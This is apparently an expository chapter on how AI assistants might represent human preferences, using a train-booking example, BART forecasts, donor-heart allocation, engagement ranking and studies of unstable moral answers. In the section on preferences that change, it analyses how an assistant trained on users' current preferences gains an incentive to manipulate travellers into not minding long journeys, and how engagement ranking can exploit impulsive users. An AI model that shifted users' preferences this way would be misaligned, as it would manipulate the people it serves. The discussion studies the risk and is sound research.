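According to the adaptability argument for explicit representations, if circumstances change more often than preferences do, a system that stores the preferences can work out the new best action each time. For example, fares and timetables change every few months, while a traveller may value an hour at about 20 euros for years. Suppose the fare for train A rises from 60 to 80 euros. At 20 euros an hour, A now costs 140 euros in total and B still costs 130. The assistant switches to B without learning anything new about the traveller, whereas a policy that has learned only "take A" keeps booking A.

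This comparison makes the explicit design look better than it should, because few developers would train a policy on a single fare. If A's fare varied between 50 and 100 euros over the traveller's 300 past bookings, the traveller will have switched to B whenever A cost more than 70. A network can learn that pattern from the bookings without storing the value of an hour in any particular place. The argument therefore applies only to situations that differ from the past in a way the data do not cover.

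### Marschak's criterion

The economist Jacob Marschak's *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953) considers a monopolist that pays a tax on its product and has to decide how much to produce. While the tax stays the same, the manager needs only the record of past output and profit. If the government is about to set a tax that the firm has never paid, the manager can no longer tell from the record which output is most profitable. Calculating profits under the new tax requires knowing the structure behind the record, which consists of the demand curve and the firm's costs. By Marschak's criterion, a forecaster needs to know the structure only when the conditions that produced past regularities are about to change in an untried way.

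The structure helps only if it stays the same after the change. Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this requirement structural invariance and treat it as critical for evaluating any programme that nobody has tried. For the booking assistant, it means the traveller must value an hour the same after the fare rise as before. Rust objects in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that there may be no truly invariant parameters of this kind. A traveller could well value an hour differently on a crowded train than on an empty one, and a fare rise may change how crowded the trains are.

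The criterion also shows where a policy trained on varied fares will fail. Suppose the trains in the past bookings always differed by exactly one hour. Two rules would fit the data equally well: take the slower train if it saves more than 20 euros, or take it if it saves more than 20 euros per extra hour. If the slower train on a new trip takes two hours longer and saves 30 euros, the first rule selects the slower train and the second selects the faster one. The total-cost formula also selects the faster train, but only because its designer assumed that every hour counts the same.

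### Forecasting demand for a new railway

The economist Daniel McFadden tested this kind of extrapolation in the 1970s, when the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction around San Francisco. Nobody had ridden BART yet, so no record of past trips could show how many people would. McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and modelled how each person chose among the existing ways of getting to work. In a model of this kind, each way of travelling *i* has a utility Vᵢ, which is a weighted sum of features such as its cost, travel time and walking time. The probability that someone chooses it is

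P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. To forecast BART's share, the researchers calculate its utility from its fares and travel times, using the weights they have already estimated, and add it to the sum.

McFadden reported in ACCESS Magazine (2002) that the official forecast for BART's share of work trips was about 15 per cent, while the team's forecast was 6.3 per cent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. The official forecast of total ridership was also too high, at 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400 (ACCESS Magazine, 2016).

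This success is less impressive than it looks. McFadden admitted in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. The official forecast was also a weak benchmark. It was loosely based on a gravity model, which predicts traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them, and McFadden thought local enthusiasm for BART had inflated it. Beating that forecast does not show that a preference model would beat a well-trained flexible learner.

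A closely related model did much worse. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, Kenneth Train (1977) fitted it to the choices that 771 workers made before BART opened. The model predicted that 7.53 per cent of a later sample would walk to BART and take it to work, but only 0.63 per cent (four people) did. It predicted that 12.3 per cent would take BART in total, including those who reached it by car or bus, but only 6.8 per cent did.

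Kenneth Train looked for the cause of the overprediction. The formula assumes that adding an option leaves the ratio between the other options' probabilities unchanged, which can exaggerate the total share of several similar options. But two models without this assumption still predicted 35 and 22 per cent too much public transport use, compared with 37 per cent for the original, so the assumption was not the main problem. Some of the input data were also wrong, because the simulated network had too many bus lines, which made walks to the bus look too short. The remaining cause concerned preferences. After the opening, Kenneth Train found that something outside the model put people off walking to BART, and that it had no equivalent among the earlier ways of travelling, so a model fitted before the opening could not have included it.

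### Economic models and flexible learners

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) makes a fairer comparison by fitting two economic models and two flexible learners to the same data. The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Participants saw lotteries with two possible prizes and stated the certain sum they considered as good as each lottery. The economic models were expected utility with a single number for attitude to risk, and cumulative prospect theory, which also describes how people distort probabilities. The flexible learners were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives more weight to similar examples.

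When the researchers trained and tested the models on answers from the same group, both flexible learners beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's average error was only 6 per cent higher than the random forest's. Then they trained each model on one group and tested it on another. In these tests, the random forest was sometimes much worse than prospect theory and rarely much better. The researchers divided each error by the lowest error any method achieved when trained on the new group's own answers. In the middle 90 per cent of cases, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

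The economic models had an advantage because they handled new lotteries better, while new people were equally hard to predict for every method. Andrews and colleagues tested whether flexible learners did worse because they picked up the quirks of one group and wrongly applied them to another. They used 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had judged the same 27 lotteries, and the difference in transfer errors disappeared.

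In a stylised example from the same paper, someone values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. A decision tree trained on this one answer predicts 3 dollars for every lottery, even one that pays 20 dollars with a probability of 10 per cent and 10 dollars otherwise, and so can't pay less than 10. An expected-utility model fitted to the same answer predicts about 10.9 dollars for this second lottery, close to the person's own valuation of 11.

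*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey of the field, also concludes that the economic model has the advantage precisely when the task requires extrapolation. When it doesn't, flexible learners often do better. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated people who followed five choice rules, such as comparing options on the most important attribute first, and drew the training and test choices from the same distribution. The more flexible models generally recovered the rules better than the standard parametric model did.

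More varied data also narrow the gap. The economic models had a smaller lead when Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one. For a booking network trained on millions of journeys, few situations may be new. The evidence also supports structure more directly than explicitness. A lookup table compiled from the fitted expected-utility model would make the same predictions for new lotteries, but nobody could read an attitude to risk from it.

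### Allocating donor hearts

The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues applies a stored preference to a much larger problem. US hospitals have fewer donor hearts than patients who need them. The current policy ranks patients in 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood match and distance, then by waiting time within each tier. Experts wrote these rules by hand, and the rules include no goal for the system as a whole.

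Earlier projects asked people which of two patients should come first, or which attribute of a patient matters more. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking such questions confuses means with ends. A person who says that urgent cases should come first may want fewer deaths on the waiting list, but whether that ranking reduces deaths depends on how many hearts become available and who else is waiting. The researchers therefore asked people to compare outcomes of the whole system. In one question, option B produced 10.4 extra years of life per donor heart, compared with 9.7 under option A, and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could choose A, choose B or answer that it was too close to call.

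The outcomes in the questions were hypothetical and did not have to be possible under any existing policy. If donor supply or medical practice changes, the researchers can therefore apply the same preferences to the newly possible outcomes.

The questioning had two phases. With linear utilities, six weights that add up to one describe each person's preferences. In the first phase, the computer keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far and picks a question that cuts through the middle of this collection, so either answer rules out a large part of it. This usually works quickly, but it can stall before the weights are precise. After at most 30 questions, the computer switches to a second phase, which starts with a fine grid of candidate weights. It repeatedly takes a random sample of the remaining candidates, uses the person's answers to sort the sample, and discards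 all candidates that this order rules out. Each round removes at least half of the remaining candidates on average. If the answers are consistent, the procedure is certain to reach the required precision.

The 26 people who finished needed between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. Each then answered ten more to test the fitted weights. Excluding answers of "too close to call", the weights predicted 80 per cent of these choices exactly. Most errors were near-ties, and accuracy rose to 93.6 per cent when the researchers forgave those in which the two options differed by no more than 0.1 in utility.

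The researchers also tested whether people's written explanations contain information that the six fitted weights leave out. Thirteen respondents had explained at least one of their choices in writing. Three language models received these people's answers and explanations, and in some versions the weights too, and predicted each person's ten held-out answers. The weights alone predicted 82.3 per cent of the answers correctly, and the best language model predicted 79.2 per cent. Adding the weights improved every language model by 6 to 8 percentage points. The result is good evidence that the linear weights capture most of what these respondents wanted. It is weak evidence that language models can't do as well, because the difference was only four answers out of 130 and at least two of the three models were small.

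To turn the weights into a policy, the researchers averaged them across respondents. They then calculated which allocation of the hearts donated from January to March 2019 would have scored highest if every donor and patient had been known in advance. They trained a small neural network to imitate that allocation without this advance knowledge. The policy scores each patient by adding a correction from the network to the predicted gain in life years. The researchers tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019.

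| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Life years only | Optimised policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
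| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of the best possible score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy reached 0.95 of the best score possible with hindsight, while the current policy reached 0.66. Most of this improvement did not require anyone's preferences, because a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years reached 0.92. The elicited weights added the remaining 0.03, mainly through more transplants for two groups of patients. Compared with the greedy rule, the optimised policy gained 0.11 fewer life years per heart and raised the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by 5.4 percentage points. It also beat the current policy on every objective except distance, so almost anyone who doesn't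 put a very large weight on distance would prefer it.

The researchers scored the policies with the same utility function that they had trained the network to maximise, so the figure of 0.95 measures how well the optimisation worked and does not show that the weights are right. The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. The researchers excluded 22 others who stopped early, after about eight questions on average. If people whose preferences don't fit a weighted sum found the questions harder and gave up more often, the accuracy figures are too favourable to the linear model. The respondents who finished also disagreed a good deal. For patients who are hard to match, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.16 around a mean of 0.10.

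The study did not test adaptability in the strong sense either, because the nine test months directly followed the training months, under the same medical conditions. It does show that a designer can combine an explicit preference with learned behaviour. The policy that allocates the hearts is a network trained by imitation. The explicit preference determined what the network learned to imitate, but the network doesn't use the six weights when a heart becomes available.

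### When the model lacks an attribute

A stored preference can also produce confident mistakes. Suppose the railway introduces a night train that costs 30 euros and takes 8 hours. At 20 euros an hour, its total cost is 190 euros, far more than A at its original 120 or B at 130, so the assistant rejects it. But the traveller would sleep for seven of those hours and might not mind them. If only the waking hour counts, the total cost is 50 euros and the night train is the best option. The figure of 20 euros is still correct for the daytime journeys it came from, but the model has no attribute for whether the traveller is awake.

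Assigning a single value to a person's time is crude, because the value depends on how they are travelling. In Kenneth Train's model, commuters valued an hour saved from driving at 227 per cent of their hourly wage, from walking at 243 per cent, and from public transport at 91 per cent. An assistant that learned the value of an hour from someone's car journeys would book faster, more expensive trains than that person wants.

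Collaborative filtering sometimes works better here, because it can recommend the night train based on other travellers' choices, without any attribute for sleep. A network fitted only to this traveller's 300 daytime bookings has no data on night trains and could overrate or underrate them.

Designers can reduce the risk by recording where a preference came from. If the 20 euros came from journeys of two to four hours, the assistant should ask the traveller about an eight-hour journey instead of rejecting it. Otherwise, when the assistant makes the booking itself, the mistake may go unnoticed, because the traveller never sees the night train and so has no reason to complain. Asking about unfamiliar options in advance can also help. McFadden concluded from later work that well-structured hypothetical choices make forecasts of demand for new products much more accurate.

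### Preferences that change

The adaptability argument assumes that preferences are fairly stable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that preferences often change and that software is one of the causes. In their framework, the environment in which people choose, what they are able to do, and their past behaviour shape their preferences. Their preferences in turn influence what they do. The paper proposes a research field, supports the proposal with earlier findings in psychology, and contains no new experiment.

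Suppose the assistant lists slow, cheap trains first. The traveller books a few, gets used to working on board and minds the long journeys less. The assistant observes these bookings, lowers its estimate of the value of an hour and lists even slower trains. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar loop in commercial recommender systems, driven by the operator's interest in clicks and purchases. Most of these systems infer preferences from behaviour, so the loop doesn't depend on an explicit representation. But if an explicit representation records that the value fell from 40 euros to 10 over two years, the traveller can see the change and object to it, though they can't tell from the numbers alone what caused it.

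Storing the preference can also create an incentive to change it. Suppose developers train an assistant to minimise the traveller's total cost over several years, always calculated with the traveller's current value of an hour. For a traveller who values an hour at 40 euros, the assistant's best option at the original fares is B, with a total cost of 170 euros. If the traveller no longer cares about time at all, the total cost of A is 60 euros. The assistant's score improves by 110 euros per trip although the trains are the same, so training would favour any behaviour that makes travellers indifferent to long journeys.

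Calculating the cost with the traveller's *original* value of an hour removes this incentive, but the assistant then ignores changes that the traveller welcomes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show more generally that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They compare eight ways of defining success when preferences can change, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

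Franklin and colleagues think that the answer depends partly on people's preferences about their own preferences. A traveller may want to become more patient, or may resent having become so. People may also accept a change that results from learning but reject the same change if it results from hidden manipulation. A total-cost formula does not represent these attitudes. A designer could add them, for example through a setting that prevents the assistant from updating the value of an hour without the traveller's consent.

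### Editing a preference or retraining a policy

After a pay rise, a traveller can edit the stored value of an hour from 20 euros to 40, and the next booking will reflect it. A policy trained by imitation has to learn the change from new bookings. As a rough model, suppose it acts on the average value of an hour implied by all its data. After 300 bookings at 20 euros, it needs another 300 at 40 before the average reaches 30 and the policy switches from A to B. At one booking a week, that takes almost six years. Developers can shorten the delay by giving recent bookings more weight, but each estimate then uses less data.

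The delay may never end if the assistant makes all the bookings itself. The new records then contain the assistant's choices, and retraining on them reinforces the old pattern. The data won't show any effect of the pay rise until the traveller overrides the assistant or answers questions.

Andrews and colleagues compared each model's error on a new group of people with its error after refitting to that group's answers. Refitting made a large difference to the flexible learners and a much smaller one to the economic models. This suggests that an explicit model needs fresh data less often, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment moved models between groups and did not follow the same people over time.

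The heart-transplant policy falls between the two designs. If the public came to care more about patients who are hard to match, the researchers could raise the weight given to those patients, recalculate the best allocation for past months and retrain the network. This would take computing time but no new survey, because the researchers would still have the other weights. The new weight would have no effect until the network was retrained.

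The weakness of editing is that someone has to notice the change and know which number to edit. A traveller who starts to find long journeys tiring may begin to book faster trains, and a system that learns from those bookings can respond before the traveller has thought about the change. Other changes don't correspond to any number in the model. New parents who need space for a pram can't express this by changing the value of an hour, so the designer has to add an attribute for that space.

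## When choices and statements both mislead

An assistant can learn what a traveller wants from their bookings or from their answers to questions, whether it stores the result as a number or trains a policy on it. Both can mislead. A traveller may book the slow train because the fast one was on the second page of results, and may say they like early departures even though they missed the last three.

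### Choices made in ignorance or temptation

Many methods for inferring preferences treat people's errors as random noise that averages out over enough choices, but systematic errors do not. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values.

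The method starts from a model of people as flawed planners, who can have false beliefs and can discount the future *hyperbolically*. This means dividing the value of an outcome *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the 100.

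In the paper's main example, Alice walks through a small town to find lunch. Suppose a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 12 to her, a donut is worth 5, and *k* is 1. At the start, the donut shop is 3 steps away and the café is 5, so the donut's discounted value is 5/4 = 1.25 and the meal's is 12/6 = 2. She sets off for the café by the shortest route, which passes the donut shop. At the shop door, the donut's value is 5 and the meal, still 2 steps away, has a discounted value of 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a 7-step route that avoids the shop. At the start, the meal's discounted value by this route is 12/8 = 1.5, still more than the donut's 1.25.

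Evans and colleagues' program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness, and gives more probability to those that would make the observed path likely. Alice ate a donut at one branch of a shop when another branch was closer. If she knew about the closer branch, she probably wanted to eat at the café.

In a test with three lunches, the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 27 also inferred a preference for the café, a result that could easily arise by chance. Another experiment gives better support. Its 120 participants first saw evidence that the person liked the café, then rated explanations for the person's path. They rated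 giving in to temptation highest for a path like Alice's and avoiding temptation highest for one like Beth's. Without that evidence, both people and the program more often explained the paths by ignorance or a simple preference.

These experiments compare the program's inferences with other people's guesses, and nobody knows what an invented person in a grid actually prefers. Evans and colleagues accept that the field needs a better standard. Their method also resolves the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described only by assuming that people make certain mistakes, so it works only for those mistakes. The assumptions can be weaker for simple yes-or-no decisions. Laidlaw and Russell proved that an observer can identify the preferences of some imperfect decision makers exactly if the decisions involve enough uncertainty.

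### Engagement and what users value

Social media companies have far more behaviour to learn from than a booking assistant does, and they commonly rank posts by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, replies and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that ranking this way can fail users even if the company wants only to make them happy.

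Their model splits the user in two. A reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and each item costs it *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, its interest continues with probability *q*. An impulsive self reacts faster, and with probability *p* it moves on to the next item whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness", as with potato chips. The expected length of a visit and its expected net value to the reflective self are

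items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. If the net value would be negative, the user does not open the app. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
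| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company that measures only the length of visits sees 15 items in each of the last two rows, although one user gains nothing and the other gains 7.5. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the company can change only *p*, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the company pushes *p* any further, the user quits and engagement drops to zero.

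Moreish content is not always bad for users, because it may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises with *p* as 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the net value climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about 0.9. Engagement rises throughout, so it stops being a good guide to net value once *p* passes 0.5. The model also assumes that the reflective self's values are the user's real preferences, which someone who enjoys an idle evening of videos might reject.

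In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. They recruited 806 US users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users judged the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones. The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking relative to the chronological one, in standard deviations.

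| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so their behaviour appears to favour it. When asked, users favoured it only slightly overall and disfavoured it for political tweets. Behaviour and statements therefore clearly conflict for political tweets, but the study does not show that users dislike the engagement ranking as a whole.

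Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking by stated preference, choosing the ten tweets that each user valued most from the roughly 20 they had judged. This ranking contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets by the user's political opponents, so users might see less that challenges their views. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally valued tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side.

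These simulations had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. Ranking by stated preference also doesn't always favour a person's own group. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

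### Answers that depend on how one asks

Asking people what they prefer gives them a chance to reflect, but it can also shape their answer. The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked is the *preference reversal*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied. Suppose one bet offers a 90 per cent chance of 10 euros and another a 15 per cent chance of 70 euros. With bets like these, many people choose the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one, say 12 euros against 8. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the prize. An assistant that stored the prices as utilities would pick the bet the person turned down.

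Adding an option can also reverse a preference. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with invented numbers. Seventy per cent of people choose a trip to Paris and 30 per cent choose London, with free coffee included in both. The seller then adds the London trip without coffee. Nobody has a reason to take it, since the original London trip is the same but includes coffee, yet the share choosing London *with* coffee rises to 40 per cent.

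Under the Bradley–Terry model, this cannot happen, because the ratio between Paris and London with coffee has to stay at 70 to 30. A system that fits the model to the original menu infers that the utility of Paris exceeds that of London by log(70/30), or about 0.85. If nobody takes the trip without coffee, the same calculation for the longer menu gives log(60/40), or about 0.41. The same people appear to prefer Paris about half as strongly, although nothing about Paris or London has changed.

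De Peuter and colleagues start from a theory in which people have stable preferences but perceive them imperfectly. A person has a noisy estimate of each option's overall value and also notices, with some errors, which option is better on each attribute. London with coffee is better than London without coffee on one attribute and equal on the rest, which gives the person an extra reason to rate it highly. No comparison helps Paris as much. A system that models this process can allow for the menu's effect and infer the same utilities from both menus.

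The exact calculation is too slow to use, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. They tested the networks on people's judgments of which of two voting districts was more compact. Other participants had ranked some of these districts from most to least compact, so the researchers could compare the utilities inferred from the choices with those rankings. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

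| Model of choice | Error on new choices (lower is better) | Agreement with separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Linear context logit, which learns menu effects from data | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Noisy-perception model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Combination of the last two | 3,276 | 0.53 |

An agreement of 0.62 means that about 81 per cent of pairs are in the same order, compared with 58 per cent for an agreement of 0.16. The noisy-perception model predicted new choices slightly worse than the linear context logit, but its utilities agreed much better with the rankings. A system can therefore predict people's choices well and still be wrong about the utilities behind them. The test is limited because people perceive compactness rather than want it, and because there were only six sets of rankings. The researchers also had to build in assumptions about plausible parameter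 values to get utilities that matched the rankings.

### The same moral question on different days

People can give different answers when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one case, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited 5 years and could work 10 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependent, has waited 7 years and could work 30 hours, but is overweight. Sixty-three per cent of answers favoured A, and on average people departed from their own usual answer 14 per cent of the time.

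In two studies that repeated questions, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. They almost never changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study answered every repeated question consistently.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. In the larger study's controversial cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case. They changed their answers most when the weights fitted to their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. Close calls also caused most of the prediction errors in the heart-transplant study. If someone is almost indifferent, a system that picks the wrong option makes only a small mistake by that person's own standards, though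 the choice matters a great deal to the patients.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed 6 to 20 per cent of their answers on average, depending on the case. Close calls do not fully explain these changes. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the more the models differed. Some people used fewer of the patients' features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. The error in predicting answers was 5 to 16 per cent higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

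A system should treat random variation in someone's answers differently from a real change of view. If each answer has an independent 14 per cent chance of departing from the person's settled view, the majority of three answers departs from it only about 5 per cent of the time, so the system can ask three times and take the majority answer. But if someone decides in the second week that a patient's weight should not count, averaging the answers from both weeks gives the patient's weight half its old importance, which the person never thought right. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a system should then follow the earlier view, the later one, an average or something else depends on why the view changed. A system can learn little about that reason from choices alone.

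Asking people for their reasons can change the preferences it is meant to clarify. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature of the patients was relevant as they reasoned about it. Two of them changed their minds about the relevance of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. The later answer may well be better because the person has thought about it, but the interview helped to produce it.

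### Are preferences the right thing to represent?

So far the difficulty has been finding out what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences would be the wrong target even if they were known.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first object that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. Suppose two travellers always take the train instead of flying, one to reduce emissions and the other out of fear. Their recorded preferences are identical, but if an airline introduces an electric plane, the first traveller may want to fly and the second will not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to model decisions in stages. A person evaluates the options by several distinct values, weighs these values against one another where possible, and then decides.

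People cannot always rank their options or call them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two or to call them equal, but a utility function has to do one or the other. Such cases may be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that Cettolin and Riedl found in 2019 that about half of the participants in two experiments made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

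Preferences can also change or adapt to bad circumstances, and a theory of how to satisfy them does not determine which ones deserve to be satisfied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system should follow the norms of its role. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the values behind a request, and refuses to harm others. They argue that developers already do something similar when they train language models on human comparisons. The people who compare the answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they would like to receive it themselves.

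The argument is weaker for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give travel planning as a case where people readily trade time against comfort, so a single score can be appropriate. They also accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. Under their proposal, the assistant uses those preferences as information about the user, and a separate standard determines what counts as help.

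Some of the objections apply more to simple utility functions than to preferences in general. CP-nets and sets of utility functions can leave options unranked, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend tools of this kind. Other models add some of the missing context. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that preferences reflect a person's expertise, values, culture and current situation, and that systems should model these factors for each user. *From Weights to Words* (2026) starts from a standard Bradley–Terry model of choices in moral dilemmas and has a language model describe dimensions of preference in words. A dimension labelled "avoids emissions" would distinguish the two travellers.

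But a label does not fully explain a reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action is *helpful* requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. A fixed helpfulness score cannot replace that reasoning. No model of a person's preferences, however rich, can establish that those preferences are acceptable. The case against preferences is therefore strong for general assistants that face moral questions, but weak for software that books trains.

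Norms have many of the same problems. Someone has to state them, and statements about norms are no more stable than statements about preferences. Boerstler and colleagues asked people who *should* get the kidney, and some of these moral judgements changed from day to day. Li adds that when communities have to work out and express their own norms, the result depends on their institutions for doing so, which could deepen existing inequalities. A norm may also be too general to guide a decision. An assistant cannot use "Respect the user's values" to choose between train A and train B until it knows something about the user.

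### Keeping two records

Suppose a traveller says that an hour is worth 40 euros but has booked trains for a year as though it were worth 15. Train A costs 60 euros and takes 3 hours, while train B costs 90 euros and takes 2. Train A is the better choice if an hour is worth 15 euros, and train B is better if it is worth 40. An assistant with an explicit representation of preferences can store both figures with their sources, detect that they favour different trains, and ask the traveller. A policy trained only on the bookings will choose train A and will have no record of the figure the traveller stated.

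If the assistant has to decide without asking, it can combine the figures. With a weight *w* on the statement, an hour is worth 15 + 25*w* euros, so the assistant books B if *w* is above 0.6 and A if it is below. Developers could also train a policy on bookings and survey answers together. That policy would also balance the two, but the balance might depend on how many examples of each were in the data, and the traveller could not inspect or change it.

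A system that stores both figures still needs a way to weight them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and says it is unclear which layer should have authority. Further evidence can help. If the traveller books slow trains late at night and cancels them the next morning, the stated figure deserves more weight. If the 40 euros came from a hurried sign-up form and the traveller has never complained about a slow train, the bookings deserve more. Both judgements depend on which of the traveller's actions count as mistakes, and the designer or the traveller has to decide that.

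## Preferences written in ordinary language

A short text can record both figures and add context that they leave out: "Says an hour is worth 40 euros but books as though it were worth 15, mostly late at night." A language model can use this sentence and a timetable to pick a train, whereas earlier programs could store the sentence but do little with it. The written profile therefore gives designers a third option besides a formula and a policy trained on past bookings. The traveller can read and correct the profile, but how the model turns it into a booking is still learned behaviour.

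### From one correction to the next booking

Most systems of this kind go through a similar cycle. Suppose the assistant has booked a traveller a train journey with one change to get to a client meeting on a Monday morning.

1. *Gathering evidence.* The traveller cancels the ticket and buys a direct one for 15 euros more.
2. *Drafting.* A language model compares the two tickets and writes a sentence that would explain the switch: "For client meetings, prefers a direct train, even for 15 euros more."
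3. *Storing.* The assistant files the sentence with a description of the trip it came from.
4. *Retrieving.* Three weeks later, the traveller asks for a ticket to another meeting. The assistant searches for the stored trips most like this one and puts their sentences into the language model's input.
5. *Acting.* The model reads the sentences, the request and the timetable, and books a train.
6. *Revising.* If the traveller keeps the ticket, the profile stays as it is. If not, the model writes a new sentence or narrows the old one.

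The drafted sentence is a guess, because the direct train may also have left later or had power sockets, and one correction is not enough to tell which difference mattered to the traveller. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, but here the guess is written as a sentence, which the traveller can cross out.

### Profiles learned from corrections

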